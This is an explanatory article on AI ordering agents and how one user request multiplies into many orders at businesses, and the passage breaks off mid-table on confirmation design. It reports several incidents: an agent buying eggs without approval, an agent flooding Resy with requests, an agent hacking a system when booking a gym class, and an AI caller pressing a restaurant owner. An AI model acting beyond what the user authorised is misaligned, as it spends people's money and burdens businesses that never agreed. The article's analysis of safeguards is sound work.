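# AI agents that place orders with many businesses: how one instruction multiplies and how to limit it

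## Ordering agents and how an order reaches a business

An ordering agent is an AI system that can place orders, make bookings or contact businesses for a user. The user states what they want ("a biryani for lunch, to the office"), and the agent finds a restaurant, fills a cart and buys the meal. An ordinary chatbot can recommend a restaurant, but a person still places the order and may notice that the price has gone up or the address is out of date. Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, argues that agents remove part of this human check. Software interprets the page and requests the purchase, and it can place an order based on an out-of-date stock figure.

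Most ordering agents consist of a language model and a program around it. The model produces only text, so it relies on the program to act. The program gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which states the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

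A search and a purchase are both tool calls and differ little in form. Swiggy is an Indian company that delivers restaurant meals and groceries. Its *place_food_order* call, which buys a meal, requires only one input, the identifier of a saved delivery address.

People can already buy food this way in late 2026. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can search restaurants, place an order and take payment by QR code on Zomato, another Indian delivery company, according to Anthropic's *Zomato* page. Swiggy supplies ready-made connections that let users of Claude, ChatGPT and several programming tools order meals and groceries or book tables. Amazon has published an interface through which its voice assistant, Alexa+, orders restaurant food for delivery or pickup. In China, Alibaba's Qwen also takes food orders. Some people run their own agents. NDTV Food reported in January 2026 on Neil Agarwal, a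 Bengaluru entrepreneur whose agent has tea delivered to him at 5 pm.

General shopping seems to be further behind, at least in the United States. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported on a June panel where one speaker said customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase, and blamed security checks, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents. Another panellist said OpenAI had moved away from Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT. Several speakers sell products in this market, and it changes quickly enough that their account may already be dated after four months.

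### Three routes to a vendor

An agent can reach a vendor (the business that receives the order) through a software interface made for agents, through a website, or by telephone. The routes differ in how much the vendor can find out about who or what is ordering.

On the first route, the vendor or a platform acting for it publishes a set of tools. Swiggy does this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering a service's tools to any compatible AI system. Swiggy's *Changelog* (2026) records an April launch with 35 tools on three servers. Swiggy's *Build an agent* now reports 62 tools on four servers: Food, Instamart for groceries, Dineout for restaurant tables and Scenes for events.

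To call any of them, the agent needs an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that the holder may act on an account. The user logs in through a browser with a phone number and a one-time code, and Swiggy issues the token to the agent. The first token lasts five days, according to Swiggy's *Authenticate*. Before it expires, the agent can exchange it, without a new login, for one that lasts 30 days. A single permission covers every tool, so the agent can also buy meals with a token the user granted for browsing menus.

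This route gives the receiving side the most information. Swiggy knows the account, address and cart behind each call. It can also tell agent orders from others, since it applied a special spending limit to them at launch. Under Amazon's *Food Ordering SPI*, a request from Alexa+ can include identifiers for the Alexa application and the user, along with the user's access token. Alexa+ also needs permission to read the user's name, address, email and mobile number before it can preview a purchase.

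The company behind the AI assistant receives the whole conversation, but the platform, Swiggy, receives only the tool calls. The ordering call has no field for the user's original request, so Swiggy cannot tell from that call whether the user wanted one lunch or five. The restaurant deals with Swiggy and learns about the agent only if Swiggy tells it.

The second route is the ordinary website. The agent loads a page, reads the text or a screenshot, and clicks and types much as a person would. This works whether or not the vendor has agreed to it. The vendor sees a browser visit with an internet address, a login if the site requires one, and the timing of the clicks. If the agent does not identify itself, the vendor has to guess whether the visitor is a person or a program. Swiggy's *Terms and Conditions* forbid robots and similar programs from obtaining information by any means that Swiggy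 has not purposely made available.

Some developers bypass the vendor's web pages and imitate its app. In *Can My AI Agent Order Me a Burger With Mr D?*, Whitford describes doing this with Mr D, a South African delivery service that offers agents no supported way to order. He captured the requests that Mr D's app and website send to its servers, built tools that send requests in the same format, and had an agent buy him a burger over WhatsApp. The order presumably looked to Mr D like one from an ordinary customer account.

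A vendor needs no technical setup to take an order by telephone. The agent dials the number and speaks in a synthetic voice. Whoever answers hears the request, perhaps sees the caller's number, and writes down a name. The caller needs no account, and a table booking often requires no payment until the guests arrive, so the vendor has less to check than on any other route. At the panel Kahn covered, Ben Leventhal, who runs a dining rewards company, said payment fraud worried him less with reservations because diners pay at the restaurant, but agents' identity remained an unsolved problem.

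### The parties to an order

A delivered lunch can involve six parties. The user gives the instruction. The agent provider runs the agent; this may be a large AI company or a developer who builds on its model. The ordering platform, here Swiggy, lists the restaurants and passes on the orders. The vendor cooks, the payment provider moves the money, and the courier carries the food. A restaurant that sells through its own site and delivers with its own staff doesn't need the ordering platform or a separate courier.

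An order passes through the agent provider and Swiggy, but under Swiggy's terms the buyer contracts with the restaurant alone for the sale and separately with the courier for delivery. Swiggy treats the courier as an independent contractor. It describes itself as an intermediary and collects the money as payment agent for the restaurant and the courier. The agent provider is not a party to either contract, although its software determines when orders go out and how many. The provider may do this for many people at once, and Swiggy's *Power an agent platform* addresses providers that place calls for "thousands or millions of end users".

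### One lunch order, stage by stage

Suppose the user asks for the biryani and the agent uses Swiggy. The sequence below combines Swiggy's *Order food end-to-end* with the payment stage it added in July 2026. Some of Swiggy's older pages still list cash on delivery as the only way to pay, which was true at the April launch. They also list a test limit of ₹1000 (a little over ten US dollars) per food order, and it is unclear whether that still applies.

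1. The agent searches. `get_addresses` returns the user's saved addresses, `search_restaurants` finds restaurants for the chosen one, and `get_restaurant_menu` or `search_menu` returns dishes and prices. These tools only read data. An agent can call them a hundred times and buy nothing.

2. It fills a cart with `update_food_cart`. The cart sits on Swiggy's servers, so the user can open the Swiggy app, see the same cart and edit it, as Khare, in *I built an AI agent that orders food for your entire team*, points out. A cart holds food from one restaurant only, and switching restaurants empties it. `get_food_cart` then returns the items, the costs and the available ways to pay.

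3. `place_food_order` turns the cart into an order. Swiggy instructs agents to show the user the items, the cost, the payment method and the full address first, and to wait for a clear yes. According to Khare, nothing in the protocol enforces this: any agent with the general permission can make the call.

4. The user authorises payment. With UPI, India's system for instant bank transfers by phone, the order waits in a state called PENDING_PAYMENT while the user pays in a banking app or scans a QR code. Swiggy's *Pay in Chat* (2026) explains that the order becomes PLACED only once the payment succeeds. If the payment fails or time runs out, Swiggy marks the order as failed.

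5. The restaurant accepts the order or turns it down. Swiggy's terms make every order subject to this acceptance, so an order that the user has paid for can still fall through here.

6. The restaurant prepares the food. From here on `track_food_order` returns the status and the expected arrival time.

7. A courier collects the meal and delivers it. A user who chose cash parts with money for the first time at the door.

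Whether a person has to step in to authorise payment depends on the payment method. UPI requires the user to act in a second app or scan a code, so an agent with only Swiggy's tools cannot finish the purchase alone. Swiggy Money is a prepaid balance, which the company debits during the ordering call with no second app, according to Swiggy's *get_payment_options*. Cash on delivery has no payment step before the food arrives. A user who switches from UPI to Swiggy Money therefore removes a check, probably without realising it.

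Card payments are even less predictable. When Whitford paid for his burger, the first attempt failed a bank security check because the delivery address differed from the one saved with the card, and he had to complete an approval in his browser. In an earlier test, a saved card had gone through without bank approval. After that he did not want to depend on the bank, so he made the tool that charges the card fail unless he has first switched payments on at the server. Payment companies are also developing protocols that record in advance what a user has authorised.

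Amazon's interface for Alexa+ has a similar boundary under different names. `PreviewPurchase` calculates the full bill, including tax, tip and delivery fee, without charging the user. `SubmitPurchase` places the order, and Amazon tells developers never to call it without the user's confirmation because it "charges real money".

### When cancelling starts to cost money

A committed order is one that the vendor has accepted and will act on. Searches, quotations, filled carts and orders still awaiting online payment commit nobody, and abandoning them wastes none of the vendor's food.

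The agent loses the ability to undo its work a little before that point, when it places the order with a single tool call. After that, a person has to cancel the order, if anyone can. Amazon's `CancelPurchase` works only on purchases that the agent has not yet submitted. Swiggy instructs an agent whose user wants to cancel a food order to call no tool and to give the user customer care's phone number. Swiggy's page for consumers says that they can cancel in the app, which seems to conflict with this, but neither page gives the agent a way to cancel. The order summary that Agarwal's agent showed him in January warned that he could not cancel after placing the order.

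Cancelling an order starts to cost someone money when the restaurant accepts it and commits ingredients and staff time. Acceptance can come very soon after the order is placed. Hong Kong's Consumer Council describes a customer who cancelled one minute after ordering and asked for a refund. The platform refused on the grounds that the restaurant had already accepted the order and begun on the ingredients, and it declined to give him proof. Inc42's *Why Cancelling Zomato Orders Could Prove Very Costly For Home Delivery Consumers* reports a similar complaint from a customer who said Zomato's chatbot had told her she would forfeit her full bill because the company now charged for cancellations after acceptance. Inc42 found no such fee in Zomato's published policy. Two complaints don't establish how often platforms refuse refunds, but in both cases the platform cited the restaurant's acceptance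 of the order.

Who bears the cost depends on the payment method and the platform's refund policy. If the platform refuses a refund, the user has paid for an unwanted meal. If it grants one, the restaurant or the platform absorbs the cost of the food, and someone must also pay for the courier's trip if it has begun. With cash on delivery, the user can turn the courier away without paying, which leaves the businesses with the loss unless the platform can recover it later. The user may have less than a minute after the tool call to correct a mistake for free, so a user who first learns of the order from a notification at the end of a meeting has probably missed the chance.

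## How one instruction becomes many orders

The biryani needed one order at one restaurant. Suppose an office manager instead tells the agent, "Get the team lunch on Friday, everyone from their favourite place." If the team has twelve favourite restaurants, one instruction becomes twelve orders. This is called fan-out: the agent splits one instruction into several separate actions, here orders or enquiries at several businesses. The manager wanted all twelve orders, but fan-out becomes a problem when the agent places more orders than the user had in mind.

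### Where the extra orders come from

**Some requests need several vendors.** On Swiggy, the team lunch requires twelve separate carts, and the agent submits them all under the permission the manager gave at login. A person placing the orders by hand would have a chance to notice a wrong address in each cart, but an agent can repeat the mistake in all twelve before anyone looks.

**Alternatives.** An agent may contact or book several businesses so that the user can keep one. A request for a table for six on Saturday might lead to three restaurant bookings, two of which someone then has to cancel. The agent can avoid this by trying the options in turn and stopping at the first success. *The Tatkal test for AI agent Instinct* (Kawale, 2026) describes such a case. Kawale asked Instinct, a personal agent that takes instructions by text message, for a short-notice train ticket from Mumbai to Pune.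 It scanned 34 trains, found no suitable seat on his first choice and moved to his fallback within 18 seconds. Kawale paid for one ticket, and holding seats on both trains would have saved very little time.

**Sub-agents.** Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, can start sub-agents for specialised tasks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. For example, one sub-agent might arrange the team's food while another prepares the meeting room, and both have a reason to order drinks. If neither can see the other's orders, the office gets two deliveries, and only someone who sees both orders can spot the mistake.

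**Unclear replies.** If the connection drops after the agent submits an order but before the reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the restaurant received it. If the restaurant did and the agent tries again, the kitchen cooks two lunches, unless the vendor can recognise the second request as a repeat. Retrying after a clear refusal doesn't carry this risk. In Kawale's test, the railway's website rejected the agent 30 times across 22 browser sessions, and the retries bought no extra tickets because no attempt had got through. Retrying is also dangerous when software fails to record that its earlier attempts succeeded, as happened in 2012 at the trading firm Knight Capital.

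**Standing requests.** The user asks once and the agent keeps acting, either on a schedule, like the 5 pm tea that Neil Agarwal's agent orders, or whenever a condition is met. With Google's price tracking, for example, the user names an item, size, colour and maximum price, and Google notifies them when the price falls far enough. Google can then buy the item from some merchants, but only after the user confirms the purchase and shipping details (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). A standing request that doesn't require confirmation can keep buying long after the user has forgotten it.

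### Counting the orders

These causes multiply one another. A rough count of the orders is

N = T × V × h × c

- T is the number of times the request is triggered.
- V is the number of vendors needed each time.
- h is the number of alternatives booked per need, which is 1 if the agent books only what it will keep.
- c is the number of committed copies per intended order, which is 1 if there are no duplicates. Lost replies and uncoordinated sub-agents both raise it.

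N counts committed orders only.

The office manager's "on Friday" could mean this Friday or every Friday. Suppose the agent reads it as every Friday and orders from 12 restaurants each time, in a month with four Fridays. It books no alternatives, so h = 1. For illustration, assume one duplicate for every ten intended orders, so c = 1.1. Then N = 4 × 12 × 1 × 1.1 = 52.8, or about 53 orders. At $60 each, they cost about $3,170.

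| Situation | T | V | h | c | Orders | Cost at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Friday, no duplicates | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 | $720 |
| Four Fridays, no duplicates | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 48 | $2,880 |
| Four Fridays with duplicates | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1.1 | 52.8 | $3,168 |
| The same, with two alternatives per need | 4 | 12 | 2 | 1.1 | 105.6 | $6,336 |

The manager has most likely overlooked T. She knows the team has twelve favourite restaurants, and she would see twelve names if the agent showed her the first Friday's orders. She probably expects one lunch costing $720. The three further Fridays add $2,160 before any duplicates, while all the duplicates over the month add $288. Duplicates are also easier to notice, because two identical lunches arrive at one desk. The second Friday's orders look valid, so a reviewer who checks only for duplicates will approve them.

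The neglected factor is different for other requests. For table bookings it is probably h, because the user can often hold three tables for free. For a single purchase over a bad connection, it is c.

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't show whether duplicates fall on the same day. If the ordering platform is slow one Friday at noon, many of that day's replies may go missing together. The month's 4.8 expected duplicates could then be about five on that Friday and none on the other three. The formula also ignores order size, so one cart with twelve portions of rice counts the same as one cart with twelve hundred.

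### Google's calls to local businesses

Since July 2025, Google has offered Search users in the United States a feature that turns one request into phone calls to several businesses. A search for "pet groomers near me" can bring up a button marked "Have AI check pricing". The user fills in one form with details such as the dog's breed and size, the services wanted and the preferred time. Google then calls several nearby groomers and emails the user their prices and availability, which takes about 30 minutes according to Google's customer help page.

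Google chooses which groomers to call. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI* (2025), a company spokesperson said that Google follows its ordinary local search rankings and calls only businesses that match the user's criteria. Before submitting the form, the user confirms that Google may call businesses and share the details with them, but the steps Google describes don't include approving a list of businesses. A related feature, "Let Google Call", asks nearby shops whether they have a product, what it costs and whether there is a promotion. Srinivasan writes that a Gemini model helps identify the best stores to call for this feature.

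These calls are enquiries. Google tells users of the pricing form that it "will not create a booking" and leaves them to contact the groomer they prefer, so N stays at zero however many businesses Google calls. Google also calls businesses to book appointments, according to its help page for businesses, once the customer has given details such as the time, type of service and party size. An appointment commits the business to keeping a slot free, but this is a much smaller commitment than a mass purchase. Elsewhere in Search, Google finds options and sends users to partner platforms to complete the booking, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

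But an enquiry takes up someone's time. Suppose Google calls five groomers for each form, and 20 dog owners submit one in the same week. The groomers receive 100 calls, and if each owner needs one groomer, at least 80 lead to no booking. The figure of five is invented, but any number above one has this effect. Because search rankings influence the choice, the same few businesses near the top may get most of the calls. Thubron raised the worry about enquiries without bookings in *Hate calling businesses?* when the feature appeared.

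Google has put some limits on the calls:

- It limits the number of calls for the same information, though its help page gives no figure.
- It avoids calling late at night or early in the morning.
- It caps how many calls a user can request. Thubron describes this cap as unspecified, with higher limits for subscribers to Google's paid AI plans.
- Each call opens with an announcement that an automated system from Google is calling for a customer.
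- A business can opt out by telling the caller something like "Please stop calling my business", or by switching the calls off in its Business Profile settings.
- Google offers these calls only in the United States, and not in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

Without the figures, a groomer cannot work out the most calls to expect in a day. It is also unclear what counts as the same information. If twenty people ask how long the wait is for a table, they are asking the same question, and Google could answer most of them from a single call. But owners of dogs of different breeds and sizes may each need a separate quote, and then this limit would help the groomer very little.

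Google has since expanded the feature. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced that calling for home repair, beauty and pet care would reach everyone in the United States that summer. TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026) reported a September test in which Pixel 11 owners could have the Gemini assistant make calls. In November, Ask Maps, part of Google Maps, began finding appointments online and calling local businesses (Southern, 2026, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses*). A business that gets calls from all three services would want to know whether one limit covers them together.

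### What has gone wrong so far

The cases below involve unapproved purchases, wrong quantities and excessive traffic, but none clearly shows one prompt producing unwanted orders at many vendors. Such a case may have happened without being widely reported.

In the best-known case, Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", according to his account in the AI Incident Database. Operator went beyond comparing prices and bought the eggs without his approval. This was one unwanted order at one vendor, and the database's *Incident 1028* records its cost as $31.43.

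A second egg order went wrong in quantity. N in the formula was 1, so nothing had multiplied. In *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) describes how an agent working from a photo of investor Matt Smith's shopping list put four cartons of 18 eggs in his cart, although the list had no eggs on it. Smith checked out the cart himself and received 72 eggs.

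Instinct, the agent that bought Kawale's train ticket, produced the clearest case of a runaway request. In September 2026 a venture investor asked it for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, a New York restaurant that takes bookings through the platform Resy. The agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour, according to Ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, and checked every 0.4 seconds when new tables became available. Resy blocked the investor's account, which he discovered only when he tried to book a different meal, and later restored it. Fingerprint, which sells bot detection, relays a similar account from CNN in *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent*. The investor's one text message led to many requests, but they all went to one platform and he got no table.

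British restaurants have begun to report automated enquiries too. Dave Strauss, co-owner of Bouchon Racine in London, told The Guardian about a realistic-sounding caller that said it was an AI booking system when he asked. He told it never to call again and it argued with him, according to Infostart's *Máris kiborították a randalírozó AI-ügynökök az éttermeseket* (2026). Strauss could not tell whether the same agent was calling other restaurants for the same booking. Nobody has published comprehensive figures on the scale of the problem in British hospitality, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

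There is older evidence of bots holding several bookings at once. In The Star's *Restaurant owners are fed up with reservation-hoarding bots* (2023), a manager at Double Chicken Please, a New York bar, described signs of a bot booking, including accounts with a history of back-to-back reservations at peak times. These bookings came through brokers, so someone presumably wanted the extra reservations. Ynet now reports that New York restaurateurs complain of automated bookings that fall through. Agents that book alternatives and drop the spares could explain this, but diners also change their plans.

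The closest case to unwanted orders at several vendors is a Stockholm café that an AI runs as a continuing task. Willison (2026) quotes an account that the AI often sends suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order it placed by mistake. He objects that the experiment takes up the time of people who never agreed to it. The account seems to describe separate mistakes over time rather than one decision that went out to many suppliers. But it shows that an agent's attempt to undo an order can create more work for the vendor than the order did.

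In a well-known case at Taco Bell, a person ordered 18,000 cups of water as a prank on the chain's own ordering AI, according to reports in the AI Incident Database. This is not an example of an agent turning one instruction into many orders, because the customer wasn't using an agent.

A month of surplus lunches from twelve restaurants is therefore an inferred risk. Standing requests have run out of control, and older bots have made multiple bookings. Because of how the software works, lost replies or uncoordinated sub-agents can also cause duplicate orders, but neither was the cause in these cases. An accident across many vendors would also be hard to recognise, because each restaurant would receive one ordinary-looking order. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that a retailer may recognise the company behind an agent without identifying the particular agent, while the payment service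 may label the same customer differently. Someone would have to match those records to see that twelve separate complaints came from one mistake.

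## What unwanted and surplus orders do to businesses

Each of the twelve restaurants in the office manager's case sees one ordinary order and cooks it. If nobody wants the food, either the office manager or the restaurants bear the loss, depending on how she paid and whether she gets a refund, as with any cancelled order. When nobody shows up for a table booked without a deposit, the restaurant bears the whole loss.

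These losses can fall on people who never chose to deal with an agent:

| Loss | Who bears it | What they can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cooked food that nobody collects | Restaurant, or the platform if it covers the refund | The price, if the customer has paid; rarely the food |
| A table held for nobody | Restaurant | A deposit or cancellation fee, or the takings if another guest fills the table |
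| Packaged goods set aside | Shop | The goods, but not the sales it missed meanwhile |
| Time spent on calls, emails and cancellations | Staff and owner | Almost nothing, because nobody pays for an enquiry |
| A wasted trip, or a penalty for lateness | Courier | The fare or the penalty, if the platform agrees |
| A disputed fee or card payment | Restaurant | The money if it wins, but not the hours spent arguing |
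| Genuine customers turned away | Restaurant and those customers | Nothing, unless the customer comes back |

A refund only moves the loss to someone else, and any food the kitchen has started goes to waste either way.

The loss that is easiest to overlook is the customers a business turns away. A restaurant that looks full at 6 pm refuses a caller, then discovers at 8 pm that it had room. It sends no bill for the lost meal and may not have the caller's name, so a claim would be hard to prove, whatever the law says about who should pay.

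### Alibaba's milk tea giveaway

The largest known case of AI-placed orders overwhelming shops happened in China and involved orders that customers wanted. In January 2026 Alibaba let users of its Qwen app order and pay for food inside the chat. According to Alibaba (2026), vice president Wu Jia demonstrated this at the launch by asking Qwen for 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain store. Qwen ordered them through Taobao Instant Commerce, Alibaba's fast-delivery service, applied discounts and paid, and the drinks arrived shortly afterwards.

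This is the company's account of its own demonstration, but it is plausible. It describes one large order at one vendor, not orders spread across many businesses. The order was still much easier to place than to fill, since a shop that makes 60 drinks an hour would need 40 minutes to fill it.

The giveaway began on Friday 6 February, the first phase of a Lunar New Year promotion worth 3 billion yuan (about $430 million). Anyone who updated the app or invited a new user received a 25-yuan voucher (about $3.60) for a free milk tea. More than 300,000 drinks shops took part, including the chains Heytea, Nayuki and Luckin, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). Global Times' *AI giants ramp up user competition* (2026) reported that the vouchers had no minimum spend, and they also covered meals and groceries. GMT8 Press put the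 maximum at 21 vouchers per person, so one user could order many times.

Ordering took very little effort. According to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), the user typed something like "I want to order a milk tea", and Qwen suggested drinks from nearby shops. The user picked one and said how they wanted it made. For users of Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, Qwen already had the delivery address and took payment with one tap. A person therefore chose and paid for each drink.

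Alibaba counted 10 million orders in the first nine hours. Spread evenly over 300,000 shops, that would be about 33 orders each, or fewer than four an hour, which almost any tea shop could handle. The distribution must have been very uneven, with popular shops in busy districts getting far more orders than most. An average across all vendors would not have shown this.

A shop owner quoted in RealTime Mandarin's *AI agents compete in Spring Festival marketing push*, a newsletter for people learning Chinese, estimated that orders were several times the usual number but was too busy to check. Many outlets closed because they lacked the staff to keep up. A courier said that all his deliveries were late and that he was disputing the platform's penalties, but that he could do nothing about drinks the shops hadn't made. Excélsior's *Locura en China* describes videos of printers producing order slips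 nonstop, long rows of cups on the counters, and crowds of couriers on motorcycles waiting outside. These clips and quotations show that some shops were in serious trouble, but not how many closed or how many drinks went to waste.

By Sunday Qwen had announced that it was overloaded, and Alibaba temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. Malay Mail's *Qwen hits capacity* (2026) reports that when Reuters tried to buy something through the app on Monday, Qwen repeatedly refused because too many people were taking part. Existing vouchers remained valid until 28 February. None of these reports describes a limit based on how many drinks each shop could make. Excélsior reports that Qwen advised some frustrated users to order through Meituan, a rival delivery platform. That would have reduced the load on Alibaba's servers, but presumably many of the same shops would still have had to make the drinks.

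Wang (2026), writing for Alibaba, reports more than 120 million orders in the six days from 6 to 11 February. That is an average of roughly 830,000 an hour, day and night, compared with 1.1 million an hour in the first nine hours. The six-day total can't be divided among the tea shops, because Alibaba had added groceries and cinema tickets to the app.

Very large numbers of people each asked Qwen for a drink because Alibaba was paying. Qwen did not turn one prompt into many orders, but the campaign is evidence of what happens when ordering becomes much easier than filling the orders. Li Hao, a delivery driver who spoke to NPR, claimed his free tea and never used Qwen again.

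People can cause a surge like this without AI. On 12 October 2026 the tea chain Chagee offered two drinks for the price of one to celebrate a tennis title won by Zheng Qinwen, who advertises the brand. Each account could use the offer once, and only through Chagee's mini-program, a small app inside WeChat. The mini-program crashed. Staff at two Hangzhou shops told Qilu Evening News that more than a hundred drinks were waiting and new orders would take over an hour (*霸王茶姬接不住爆单犯了低级失误*, 2026). People who ordered at the counter or through other delivery apps faced the same wait, although they couldn't use the offer.

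Chagee promised its staff 13.5 million yuan, including 10 million for bonuses and the rest for team events, according to *霸王茶姬爆单店员忙崩溃 公司奖1350万 买一赠一活动引发热议* (2026). The company had caused the rush and had a direct reason to compensate the people who worked through it. An agent provider has no such relationship with the staff of the shops it orders from.

The extra sales may not make up for the work either. During an earlier round of heavily subsidised orders in 2025, the chief executive of the tea chain Guming said shops' net revenue was about 4 to 5 yuan per order (The Standard, *Bubble tea maker warns delivery war not sustainable*). At 60 drinks an hour, that is 240 to 300 yuan an hour, or roughly $34 to $43. Shops may have received more or less than this per order with Qwen's vouchers.

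### How long a backlog lasts

A short burst of orders can occupy a shop for the rest of the day. Suppose a shop makes 60 drinks an hour. It receives 300 orders in the first hour and 30 an hour after that. By the end of the first hour it has made 60 drinks and is 240 behind. From then on it makes 60 an hour while 30 new orders arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour. The time it needs to catch up is

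hours to catch up = backlog ÷ (drinks made per hour − new orders per hour) = 240 ÷ (60 − 30) = 8

| End of hour | Drinks still to make | Wait for someone ordering now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 180 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 120 | 2 hours |
| 7 | 60 | 1 hour |
| 9 | 0 | None |

During those eight hours, another 240 people who had nothing to do with the rush order at the normal pace, and they wait two hours on average. If the shop instead stops taking orders, it clears the backlog in four hours but turns away 120 customers in that time.

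How long the shop takes to catch up depends heavily on how busy it normally is. With 45 new orders an hour instead of 30, it needs 16 hours. At 60 or more, it never catches up unless it adds staff or customers give up. Surplus orders that a quiet shop would absorb can therefore badly hurt one that already runs near its limit.

This arithmetic assumes that the shop keeps working at full speed, which may be optimistic. Shenzhen Government Online reported on Wang Qian, who ordered a milk tea in Beijing at 12:30 pm during a popular autumn promotion in 2025, with no AI agent involved. The system gave her queue number 1,085. At 3 pm, over 200 orders were still ahead of hers. If her number was her place in the queue, the brand had been clearing about 350 orders an hour and should have reached hers about 35 minutes later. At 7 pm she still had no tea. Perhaps the ingredients ran out, or there were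 too few couriers.

A long backlog also turns wanted orders into unwanted ones. Someone who ordered a drink at lunch may refuse it at 5 pm, after the shop has made it. Cancelling helps the shop only if the customer does it before staff start making the drink. If customers cancelled all 240 outstanding orders at the end of the first hour, the shop would have no backlog.

### Tables held for nobody

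Surplus bookings are especially costly for restaurants because a table left empty at eight on Saturday can't be sold on Sunday, whereas a tea shop can still work through a backlog of orders late. Restaurants had this problem well before AI agents. Prospect described chefs complaining on Instagram about no-shows when restaurants reopened after their pandemic closures, and counted no-shows among the drawbacks of replacing the telephone with online booking.

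Fernando Moya owns Antoñita, a small neighbourhood restaurant in Madrid where a meal costs 20 to 30 euros. In El Español's *Fernando, el hostelero que 'pilla' a los que hacen 4 reservas* (2026), he describes turning guests away because he is fully booked an hour before service, then ending up half empty when some customers cancel five minutes before their booking or don't appear. His booking software warns him when a customer has also reserved elsewhere, and over one weekend it flagged more than 20 such tables. Some of those customers had booked up to four restaurants, including his.

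These were human diners doing what the previous section called booking alternatives. If a group books h restaurants and eats at one, the other h − 1 bookings go unused, which is half of them with two bookings and three quarters with four. An agent doesn't change this proportion, but it removes the effort of making extra bookings, and that effort may be what stops most people from making them.

Moya sends reminders on the day of the booking. About 20% of customers don't answer, and they usually don't come. He keeps their tables anyway because he doesn't think customers are obliged to reconfirm. He could charge a deposit, but other owners told him their bookings fell when they did. If his restaurant had 40 seats and each guest spent 25 euros, a half-empty sitting would cost him 500 euros in sales, even though he had turned away people who would have spent that money.

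TheFork, a booking platform, studied 13 European countries and estimated that no-shows and multiple bookings cost restaurants between 5% and 20% of turnover, according to El Español. The range is wide, and TheFork sells services to restaurants, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. Even a 5% loss would matter to a business with thin margins.

Kwok's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* reports that bots and brokers failed to show up at four times the rate of Resy's general users from April to October 2024, according to Resy's data. They also cancelled within 24 hours of the meal at twice the rate. Kwok doesn't give the rates for general users, so the number of empty tables can't be calculated. If 3 in 100 bookings by general users ended in a no-show, 12 in 100 bookings by bots and brokers would have.

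These multiples do not apply directly to ordering agents. A broker books tables in the hope of selling them, and the ones it cannot sell stay empty. Someone who asks an agent to book dinner probably intends to go. An agent that books one table for that person might have a no-show rate no higher than the person's own, but one that books three and forgets to cancel two would have a far higher rate than a broker. Nobody seems to have published no-show figures for personal AI agents.

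Businesses lose staff time as well as sales. Faye Chen, co-founder of Double Chicken Please, told Kwok that fake reservations put unfair stress on her host, who has to deal with them at the door. Sean Feeney, who runs several New York restaurants, said bookings from resale platforms carry the wrong names and phone numbers. Without the right number, a restaurant can't confirm the booking or offer the table to someone else in time. Both said fraudulent bookings had fallen since they began working with Resy to block them.

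In one old case, a single employee of the booking platform OpenTable used several email accounts to make hundreds of false reservations through its competitor Reserve, apparently to discredit it. Foodbeast's *OpenTable Employee Caught Booking Hundreds Of False Reservations On Competitor’s Site* reports hundreds of no-shows at 45 or more Chicago restaurants, many of them on Valentine's Day, when restaurants expect to earn a lot. Reserve's engineers, who could see bookings at all the restaurants, noticed a suspicious spike and worked out what was happening. The employee did this deliberately and without AI, but an agent that misread a request could produce a similar pattern of no-shows.

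Complaints about AI agents now resemble these older ones. New York restaurateurs told Ynet about automated bookings with the wrong number of guests, such as a table for five where two people arrive. The booking counts as kept, so a no-show count would miss the three empty seats. When restaurants charge for a cancellation, some customers use a chatbot to contest the fee. One sent what looked like a formal letter from a law firm. Such a letter takes minutes to generate, but someone at the restaurant has to read it and reply, and that time may be worth more than the fee.

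Kimberley Coke, whom celebrities pay to get them good tables in London, told The Guardian that when an app makes a booking, restaurants can't tell who is coming and the guest may never appear. According to Infostart, she called empty tables in December the worst thing for a restaurant. Coke competes with these agents, so she has a reason to dislike them, but restaurant owners share some of her worry.

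Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine, the owner who told an AI caller never to ring again, answers the phone himself from 11 am each day and said he would get rid of online booking if he could. Infostart wrote that the bot argued with him, but The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону* (2026) quotes him as saying that it didn't argue back, which left him unsatisfied. Jeremy King, who owns three London restaurants, says that guests will find it easier to get a good table by phone. That may keep some agents out, but his staff will spend more time answering calls, and diners who never used an agent will have to ring too.

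## Deciding what the user must confirm

A restaurant can't tell from an order whether the customer meant to place it. Usually only the user knows, so the agent has to ask for confirmation, which is the user's approval of a stated action before the agent carries it out. An agent that asks too rarely can misread "on Friday" and order four weeks of lunches, but if it asks too often, the user may start pressing "yes" without reading.

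### Four ways to ask

Suppose again that the twelve restaurants charge $60 each. The office manager could approve the task once at the start, each order separately, a complete list of orders, or only orders above some amount, here $100.

| What she approves | Prompts on one Friday | Prompts over four Fridays | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
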